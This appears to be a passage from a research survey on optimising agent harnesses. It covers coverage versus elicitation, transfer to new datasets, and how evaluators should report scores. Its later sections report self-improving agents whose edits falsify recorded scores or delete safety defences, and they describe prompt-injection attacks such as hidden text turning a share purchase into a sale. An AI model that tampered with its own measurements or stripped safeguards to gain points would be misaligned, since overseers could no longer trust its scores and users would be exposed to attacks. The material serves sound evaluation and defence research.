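On LawBench, the optimised 20B model leads the 120B model by 16.05 points at one attempt. The 120B model overtakes it at 11 attempts and is 4 points ahead at 64. That gap is four tasks out of 100 and could be chance, but the 20B model has clearly lost its large lead.

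Most of the LawBench gain is elicitation, meaning more reliable success on tasks the initial harness could already solve. The initial harness solved 53 tasks at least once, and the optimised harness solved 49 of those and seven others. The 49 tasks that both solved account for 21 of the 25 points gained at pass@1.

Coverage can fall because attempts are too similar, even if the model has not lost an ability. Chen and colleagues found that one model did best at a temperature of 0.2 for a single attempt and 0.8 for 100, since more random outputs make it more likely that at least one is right. The classification tests used a temperature of zero, and the initial harness varied its attempts by drawing new examples for each one. The optimised harness instead rebuilt its memory each time. When Kim and colleagues made it reuse one memory throughout, LawBench coverage fell from 56% to 53%, the same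 as in the initial harness, while pass@1 barely changed.

HotpotQA and AppWorld involve more interaction, because the agent searches for documents or operates simulated apps. Here the optimised harnesses came close to the stronger references overall, so Kim and colleagues looked at the hard tasks separately. The table shows coverage at 128 attempts, and the harness results are given as a range from two searches.

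| Hard tasks | Initial harness | Optimised harnesses | Stronger reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (Qwen3-8B, reference Qwen3-32B) | 70.7% | 70.7–73.2% | 78.0% |
| AppWorld (GPT-OSS-120B at medium effort, reference at high effort) | 82.5% | 88.9–92.1% | 92.1% |

On HotpotQA, optimisation added almost nothing to coverage. A new search that concentrated on hard questions raised pass@1 from 56.9% to 59.3%, almost level with the 32B model, but coverage stayed at 73.2%. In one search, all 40 candidate harnesses scored below the 32B model on hard questions at every number of attempts. But the percentages are consistent with a set of only 41 hard questions, which would make the larger model's advantage two or three questions.

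AppWorld gives the opposite result. The figures are consistent with 63 hard tasks, of which the initial harness solved 52 and the optimised ones solved 56 and 58. The same model therefore solved more tasks in the new harnesses than in the old one, which is the test for expansion. Kim and colleagues stress that neither optimised harness beat the high-effort reference. That comparison is useful for choosing between a harness search and a higher reasoning effort, but it does not count against expansion.

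A smaller model in an optimised harness can solve a wider range of tasks than a larger model in an unoptimised one. In a further HotpotQA experiment, GPT-OSS-20B solved 89.0% of all the questions at least once in its optimised harness, compared with 85.3% for GPT-OSS-120B in the initial harness.

Kim and colleagues ran the search three times on each benchmark. On every benchmark, the average gain over the initial harness shrank as the number of attempts per task grew. Some shrinkage is unavoidable where both harnesses approach 100%, as on the easy AppWorld tasks. The shrinkage is better evidence of elicitation on LawBench, where almost half the tasks remained unsolved.

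### Why interaction leaves more room

One HotpotQA question depends on who produced the film *Blow Out*. The initial harness searches once, then reuses the question as its second query. In 128 attempts, it never found the article on the producer, George Litto, and answered that the documents did not mention a producer. The optimised harness uses the name found in the first search as its second query. It found the article in 125 of 128 attempts and answered correctly in 122.

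More attempts with the initial harness would probably never have found that article, because the fault was in how the harness searched. In most classification tasks, by contrast, the prompt already contains the case to be classified. A harness can choose better examples, but it cannot look up a missing fact about the case.

Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* that more attempts cannot always make up for too few steps. For example, to find the nationality of a film's director, an agent has to find the director's name and then search for that person. An agent limited to one search cannot do this however often it tries, unless it guesses or already knows the answer. They therefore measure success against both the number of attempts and the number of steps in each.

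Their own experiment trained the model and kept the harness fixed. After training, Qwen2.5-7B solved 81 of 100 two-step questions of this kind at least once in 64 attempts, up from 77, although its pass@1 fell from 36.3% to 33.5%. Its coverage of maths problems without tools stayed at 84 out of 100. The result fits the argument, but the model solved five two-step questions it had missed before training and missed one it had solved, which is too few changes to rule out chance.

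Other evidence supports this. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) found in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* that dividing a fixed budget among parallel attempts helped most on question answering and least on tasks in a persistent environment. Harness changes also beat repeated attempts in the games that Wang and colleagues tested, where every move reveals something new.

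There is also a mathematical reason to think a harness can widen the range of tasks a model can solve. Gai, Block and Risteski (2026), in *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations*, study the problem of deciding whether a route leads from one point to another in a network of one-way links. With the harness, the model only has to tell whether one point links directly to another. The harness keeps a list of the points reached so far and queries the model about further links until it reaches the goal or runs out of points. Gai and colleagues prove that, if a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory (NL ⊄ TC⁰) is true, a transformer of fixed depth cannot solve every such problem by itself, even with a short chain of reasoning.

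They found a similar gap on competition maths. Qwen3-1.7B scored 43.6% in a harness that made 85 model calls per problem. The same model, trained on transcripts from that harness to work in one pass, levelled off near 36%, while a 4-billion-parameter model closed the gap. The proof shows that a harness can extend what a model does alone. It does not show that an automatic search will find such a harness, because it compares a harness with a model working alone, and most searches start from a harness that already contains a loop.

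### Transfer to new datasets

Kim and colleagues also tried their classification harness on three datasets that the search had not used, giving it labelled examples from each. In Lee and colleagues' own transfer test, a harness from Meta-Harness had gained on average, but that test measured accuracy and not coverage. Here, coverage at 64 attempts fell below the initial harness on all three datasets:

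- **FiNER** (numbers in financial filings): 6 points lower
- **GoEmotions** (emotions in short texts): 8 points lower
- **Banking77** (customers' requests to a bank): 11.3 points lower

On FiNER and GoEmotions, the harness had a small lead at one attempt and had lost it by two.

Kim and colleagues trace the losses to a rule in the code. If the examples contain at least 30 different labels and the labels are short, the harness uses a prompt that allows several labels in one answer. This suits LawBench, where a defendant may face several charges, but every Banking77 request has exactly one correct label. For "I need a new card and I live in the United States", the model returned both the label for ordering a card and the correct one for country support, so the answer was wrong.

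The rule convincingly explains the result on Banking77 but not those on FiNER and GoEmotions. The paper's random-guessing figures imply that FiNER has 12 labels in this test and GoEmotions 28, both below the threshold of 30. Less varied attempts could explain the losses on these two, since the harness did slightly better with one attempt and worse with two.

### How far to trust coverage

Many users need the first attempt to work, so high coverage is of little use to them. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, scores fell by a factor of two to three when a task counted as solved only if all three attempts passed, rather than at least one. When *Claw-Eval* (2026) made up to 60% of tool calls fail at random, the share of tasks solved at least once in three attempts hardly changed, but the share solved all three times fell sharply.

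Elicitation is more valuable to these users. Raising LawBench accuracy from 19% to 44% helps them far more than three extra tasks that the model solves once in 64 attempts. Coverage matters more where software tests can check the attempts, as in *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024), where the share of issues solved rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250.

A second objection is that coverage rewards guessing. Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025) show this in *Beyond Pass@k* with a set of probability problems that have only 30 possible answers, on which an untrained model eventually reached 100% coverage. They propose Cover@τ, the share of tasks on which at least a proportion τ of attempts succeed. In the invented example above, the initial harness covers all four tasks at τ = 10% but only one at τ = 50%, while the optimised harness covers two at both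 levels.

This objection applies to some of Kim and colleagues' results. They checked that both harnesses beat random guessing at four and eight attempts, but their main comparison uses 64. By the same formula, 64 random guesses among the 22 labels of the symptoms dataset would include the right one 94.9% of the time, which is about the same as either harness's score. On FiNER the figure is 99.6%. Differences in pass@64 on these datasets are therefore weak evidence of what the model can diagnose or classify. The objection is much weaker for AppWorld, because an agent is unlikely to bring several apps into the correct final state by luck.

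For maths, checking the reasoning as well as the answer also helps. Yue and colleagues read their untrained model's solutions to 25 school maths problems that it rarely solved. For 24 of the problems, they found at least one solution with correct reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) uses another model to check the reasoning.

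A task that a model never solved in 128 attempts may still be solvable. The model's true success rate could be as high as 2.3% at 95% confidence, and a model that succeeds 1% of the time has a 28% chance of failing all 128 attempts. So some of the "new" and "lost" tasks in these comparisons will be rare successes that happened to appear under only one harness. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, a model no longer solved two competition questions after training, but before training it had solved one only three times and the other only once in 1,024 attempts.

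The traces can show whether the harness solves a wider range of tasks or just succeeds more reliably, even when the counts cannot. For the *Blow Out* question, the initial harness kept sending a query that missed the article, which is much stronger evidence of a wider range than 128 failures alone.

### Estimating what a model can do

Safety evaluators use the word "elicitation" more broadly. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), applies it to any way of bringing out a model's full abilities, including prompts and tools. A harness that expands the range of solvable tasks counts as elicitation in this sense too.

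An evaluator can estimate the limit of a model's abilities with a plain harness, many attempts and a reliable way to check them, but the estimate will be too low if a better harness would let the model solve additional tasks. AISI's *More compute, more capability* warns that a score still rising when the token budget runs out is a lower bound. About 8% of its cybersecurity tasks were solved only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more. A score that has stopped rising may also be a lower bound, because the harness could be what is limiting it.

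Trying several harnesses gives a better estimate of which tasks a model can solve. *Scaling Trajectories for Complex Tasks through Recursive Self-Rewrite* (2026) ran three on 2,929 tasks. Together they solved 759, more than any one did alone, although the combined total also came from more attempts. No number of harnesses can prove that the model can't solve the remaining 2,170. One developer's safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), therefore treats any one-time test of a frontier model as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling".

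A harness can also make a model look more capable than it is. Even the ALFWorld program that never calls its model meets the definition of expansion. An evaluator therefore has to check how much of the work the model did before treating newly solved tasks as evidence of what the model can do.

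## Tampering with the score, safety regressions, and what evaluators should report

A search that optimises only a score can tamper with the measurement or remove safeguards that lower the score. Even if it does neither, each model ends up with its own harness, which makes models hard to compare.

### Interference with the measurement

The LiveMath rule exploits a badly built question but leaves the scoring alone. In *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026) use "harness tampering" to mean an edit that breaks a condition the improvement process relies on, such as the requirement that a recorded score match the measured one. (They are a different team from the one that compared AHE with parallel sampling.) In their opening example, most of the edit is harmless, but two lines falsify the recorded accuracy.

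Their classification sorts problems by where they occur and by which of seven conditions the edit breaks. A problem can occur in running a harness, scoring it, choosing which version to keep, keeping records, or passing material to later iterations. The conditions include staying within permitted access and leaving protected files intact.

Real changes have no reliable labels, so Wang and colleagues built their own test. GPT-5.6 Sol inserted pairs of edits into changes that earlier self-improving systems had recorded. One edit in each pair breaks a condition, and the other serves the same apparent purpose in the same place without breaking it. An auditing model then had to find the tampered lines in the complete change.

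| Auditor | Tampered edits found | Harmless edits flagged | Cost of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86.7% | 9.3% | $244 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 84.2% | 9.4% | $169 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 79.0% | 6.2% | $93 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 74.9% | 6.3% | $8 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 24.8% | 0.2% | $15 |

Luna finds most of the tampering for about 3% of Sol's cost. A simple classifier based on word patterns did much worse. Even when judging only lines that someone had already flagged, it was right 56.2% of the time, little better than guessing. A script that searches for suspicious words is therefore a poor substitute for an auditor that can follow the code.

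Wang and colleagues then used Luna to audit the published runs of five systems. Four search over agents or workflows. The fifth, ScientistOne, does automated research and changes its working files but not its own harness.

| System | Iterations with a finding | Findings per iteration | Findings in the final best agent's ancestry |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADAS | 84.6% | 1.12 | unknown |
| Hyperagents | 73.6% | 0.94 | 5.2 |
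| Darwin Gödel Machine | 63.1% | 1.18 | 3.5 |
| ScientistOne | 29.6% | 0.31 | 1.0 |
| AFlow | 18.3% | 0.18 | 0.3 |

These rates are based on one model's unconfirmed findings. Luna flagged 6.3% of the harmless edits in the test. At that rate, it would raise at least one false alarm in about half of clean changes containing ten such edits. Ordinary edits probably cause fewer false alarms, because the harmless edits in the test closely resembled tampering. Luna also missed a quarter of the planted cases, so the true rates could be higher or lower.

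The definition is also broad enough to count a careless mistake in a log, because it doesn't require that the edit was meant to deceive or that it raised the score. The 63.1% figure for the Darwin Gödel Machine therefore can't show how much of its improvement on SWE-bench was real.

The last column is the more worrying. In Hyperagents and the Darwin Gödel Machine, problems that entered within the first ten iterations were still present in the final agent, 80 to 100 iterations later. Going back to a clean ancestor at that point would throw away most of the search, so it makes more sense to audit during the search. According to Zhu and colleagues, HackProbe, another 2026 method, detects reward hacking while a system evolves and uses the result to select the harness again.

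An audit matters less if the proposer cannot access the scoring. In Hyperagents, 59% of the findings were in the part of the harness that does the evaluation. HarnessOpt-Bench keeps the tasks and the scorer outside the files that a proposer can edit. This should prevent the most direct forms of tampering, but not a shortcut such as the LiveMath rule.

### Safeguards that cost points

Safeguards usually make an agent a little worse at ordinary tasks, because they block some harmless actions along with the harmful ones. If a benchmark measures only completed tasks, removing safeguards can raise the score, so a search may remove them.

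Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) give figures for the size of this incentive in *EvoSafeHarness*. They tested defences on DecodingTrust-Agent, a benchmark with tasks in file management, finance and telecoms customer service. It includes direct attacks, in which the user asks for something harmful, and indirect attacks, in which harmful instructions are hidden in material the agent reads, such as an email. The table gives averages over five target models and three domains, all on held-out tasks.

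| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Direct attacks that succeed | Indirect attacks that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.1% | 50.9% | 40.4% |
| CaMeL | 69.7% | 44.3% | 31.1% |
| DRIFT | 77.1% | 49.3% | 35.2% |
| Progent | 56.4% | 14.7% | 6.3% |
| EvoSafeHarness | 79.8% | 12.6% | 7.4% |

An optimiser that started from an agent with Progent and was scored only on the first column could gain 26.7 points by deleting the defence. That is more than most of the gains in this field, and direct attacks would then succeed more than three times as often. Even EvoSafeHarness lowers the score by 3.3 points, enough for a score-driven search to select the version without it. These figures show an incentive to remove defences, but not how often optimisers do so.

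EvoSafeHarness avoids the problem by including attacks in the search. Its proposer writes both a plain-language policy and a program that can block an action whatever the target model outputs. The search measures performance on ordinary tasks, direct attacks and indirect attacks separately, so the proposer can distinguish a better defence from one that refuses everything.

In one finance task, hidden text turned the user's order to buy 45 shares into an order to sell. The harness blocked the sale because the user had asked for a purchase, even though it never detected the hidden text. Li and colleagues found that weaker target models needed this kind of check on actions, because a model that falls for an attack is also bad at detecting it.

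The search also removed safeguards. For Kimi K2.5 in telecoms, it dropped a general safety policy that lowered the score on ordinary tasks by 10 points and stopped no attack that the other checks missed. The deletion was reasonable only because the search had measured attacks as well as ordinary tasks. A search that measured only ordinary tasks would have dropped the policy even if it had been stopping every attack.

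The comparison somewhat favours EvoSafeHarness, because it had a separate search for each of the 15 combinations of model and domain, while the other defences each used one fixed version throughout. EvoSafeHarness was also much weaker than its average suggests with DeepSeek V4 Flash on file management, where 74.3% of direct attacks still succeeded, down from 94.3%.

On AgentDojo, a benchmark of indirect attacks, no attack succeeded against any of the three target models with EvoSafeHarness, although GLM-5.2 had also resisted them all without a defence. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, the published percentages are consistent with a set of only 29 attacks, 18 of which had succeeded without a defence. The improvement is large, but if the true success rate were 10%, 29 attempts would still produce no successes about one time in 20.

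Safety scores are as easy to overfit as any others. A critic in EvoSafeHarness reviews each candidate without seeing the test cases, and rejects rules that depend on details such as a particular file name. When Li and colleagues removed it, the chosen harnesses did as well as before on the search tasks but lost 19.5 points on held-out ones. (The score here is the percentage of ordinary tasks completed minus the percentage of attacks that succeed.)

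Li and colleagues also gave an adapted Meta-Harness a safety objective on another benchmark, Agent-SafetyBench, with GLM-5.2 as the target model. The harness it produced scored 47.3 on held-out tasks, compared with 61.9 for EvoSafeHarness. The published results imply a score of 52.0 for GLM-5.2 with no defence, so the general optimiser seems to have left the agent worse off than having no defence. They blame broad refusals and rules tied to the wording of known attacks.

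Optimising a prompt can improve safety without reducing usefulness. In *SafeEvolve* (2026), an evolved prompt lowered Qwen3.5-4B's score on harmful tasks from 56.5 to 43.5, while its score on harmless tasks stayed at about 83.

A benchmark can also build safety into its main score. *Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) gives a task zero credit if the agent tampers with protected resources, discloses sensitive data or takes a prohibited action. An optimiser working on that score would lose points by removing a safeguard against any of these, but the score would still give it no incentive to keep other safeguards.

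### Checking a policy before it loads

Another approach is to let an agent change its harness but verify each change against fixed rules. *Agent Harnesses Need Their eBPF* (Wang and Akella, 2026) describes ext, a system from the University of Texas that does this. The title refers to eBPF, a Linux feature that loads small programs into the core of the operating system only after a verifier has checked them.

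Coding agents such as Claude Code use fixed rules to decide, for example, when to compress the context, although the agent may know more about its task than the people who set the rules. With ext, the agent writes its own policy for running the task. A verifier must prove that the policy satisfies the specified rules before the harness loads it.

In the demonstration, Claude Opus 5.5 had a context limit of 100,000 tokens and built a server like that of the social network Mastodon. Wang and Akella report that the timing of compression determined whether the build finished. Each setup ran only once, so the demonstration illustrates the idea but is little evidence that such policies generally help.

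A proof of this kind is stronger than a test because it covers every case the rules describe, but it doesn't cover anything they leave out. Suppose the rules require a policy to keep the user's original request whenever it compresses the context. A policy that keeps the request but discards a later warning not to touch the live database would pass.

Rules about single actions can also miss harmful combinations. In the EvoSafeHarness finance tasks, selling an asset and paying an outside account are both permitted, but together they can empty the user's account. A verifier would catch this only if someone had written a rule about the sequence.

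*L3M* (2026) describes a harness in which agents write new tools in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. The checks ensure that a new tool can access only what the agent could already access. This limit is valuable, but an agent that is allowed to write its own results could still write false ones.

A verifier also depends on an accurate account of what the agent is doing. *Tether* (2026), a related system, has machine-checked proofs for its policy language, but these do not show that a separate component correctly infers the agent's actions from running processes, files and network traffic. *Tether* therefore also uses fuzzing, or testing with large numbers of generated inputs.

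Finally, a policy can satisfy every rule and still make the agent worse at its job. Verification does not replace a held-out test.

### A score belongs to a model, a harness and a protocol

Harness-Bench gives the clearest picture of how much scores depend on the harness. It has 300 office and programming tasks, and each task gives partial credit for the parts an agent completes. Yao and colleagues ran seven ready-made harnesses with ten models on 274 of the tasks, once per combination. (The other 26 tasks involve images or other media, and only seven models attempted them.)

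For nine of the ten models, the best and worst harnesses differed by 5.0 to 9.5 points. For Qwen3.8-27B the gap was 39.2 points. No harness was best for every model, and some pairs of models changed places:

| Model | Claude Code | OpenCode | Goose |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 68.5 | 67.1 | 69.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 60.0 | 69.5 | 67.0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 61.7 | 65.1 | 25.9 |

A test in Claude Code would put Terra 8.5 points ahead of Kimi K3, while a test in OpenCode would put Kimi slightly ahead. Kimi's lead is small enough to be luck, but Terra's lead clearly disappears in OpenCode.

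*MedicalHarness* (2026) proposes measuring this dependence by dividing the variation in scores into parts due to the model, the harness, how well the two suit each other, and differences between repeated runs. Among the eight strongest models in Harness-Bench, the model accounts for only about 31% of the variation in the published averages. The other 69% combines the remaining three parts, which single runs cannot separate. These eight models are close in ability, so the model's share would be larger in a more varied group.

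Choosing a harness for each model helped less than these gaps suggest. Yao and colleagues used one set of tasks to match harnesses to models, then tested the matches on other tasks. Compared with using one harness for every model, the average score changed by less than 0.2 points, and the share of tasks completed in full rose by about 2.6 points. One good shared harness may therefore be enough for comparing average scores.

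Scores on individual tasks can vary far more. In *LongHarness Bench* (2026), one task required GPT-5.6 Sol to find the odd memo in a long collection. It scored 44% without a harness, 10% in OpenCode and 100% in mini-swe-agent. On a different task, mini-swe-agent lowered the model's score from 58% to 42%.

Evaluators cannot correct for the harness by, for instance, adding a few points to any score from a plain one, because studies disagree about which models gain most. In LongHarness Bench, weaker models tended to gain more. *Beyond the Model* (2026) found that stronger models got more from an elaborate harness on newer and more complex programming tasks. *MultiVerse* (2026) ran twelve models in four harnesses made for end users and found that a low score in a bare harness does not reliably predict which combination of model and harness will benefit. Evaluators therefore have to run a combination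 to know whether it benefits.

### Two ways to misjudge a dangerous capability

Suppose a developer adds extra security once a model can solve half of a set of hazardous tasks. If the model's scores were like those of MiniMax M2.5 in Zhang and colleagues' Self-Harness experiment, it would be below the threshold in its initial harness (40.5%) and above it in the optimised one (61.9%), with no change to its weights.

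Evaluators can also make the opposite error. An evaluator who tunes a harness on the hazardous tasks themselves could conclude that a model is more dangerous than it would be in real use. In one of the searches by Xia and colleagues, the harness gained far less on another benchmark than on the tasks used in the search. A tuned harness might even contain the proposer's knowledge instead of the target model's, as in the ALFWorld program.

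Underestimating a dangerous capability is usually worse than overestimating it, because it can lead a developer to release a model with too little protection. People who want to misuse a model can also try many harnesses, so a test in one plain harness is weak evidence that a danger is absent. Evaluators should try several strong harnesses, including an optimised one, and then run the best of them on new tasks to remove the effects of luck and overfitting. For ranking models, it is better to run them all in the same harness with a fixed budget.

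EvoSafeHarness protects a service whose operator controls the harness. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without that protection, so the attack rates with no defence are the relevant ones for downloaded models.

### What to report

Each item on this list would have exposed or prevented a problem in the evidence so far.

1. **Configuration.** Give the model, harness version, reasoning effort and protocol with every score. Terra's lead over Kimi K3 on Harness-Bench depends on the harness.
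2. **Splits.** State which tasks the proposer could see, which tasks decided the winner, and which did neither. Self-Harness called its second set "held-out", although its acceptance rule used the scores.
3. **Budget.** Report the computation per task, including time and output limits, and give the initial harness the same amount as a control. On CREATE, repeated runs of the initial harness reproduced most of AHE's gain. In *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026), a higher output limit raised OpenCode's passes from 86 to 99 out of 146 on tasks where it had hit the limit before, though this could be chance.
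4. **Runs.** Report the attempts per task and every complete search, including the failures. BetterHarness's best search on telecoms customer service looked excellent, but most of its searches there gained nothing.
5. **Initial harness.** Describe it, and test a good ready-made harness alongside it. On OfficeQA, an unmodified mini-swe-agent did almost as well as the harnesses that Claude Opus 5 had optimised.
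6. **Code and records.** Release every version with its traces and a record of which version it came from. Wang, Zhang and Shao could not trace how long problems lasted in ADAS, because its published files lack that record.
7. **Shortcut and tampering audit.** Check the search as well as the final harness, then run the harness on a different benchmark or protocol. On LiveMath, one flawed answer option inflated even the held-out scores.
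8. **Safety.** Report successful attacks and completed tasks separately, before and after the search. A single total can't show whether a harness gained points by completing more work or by refusing more requests.
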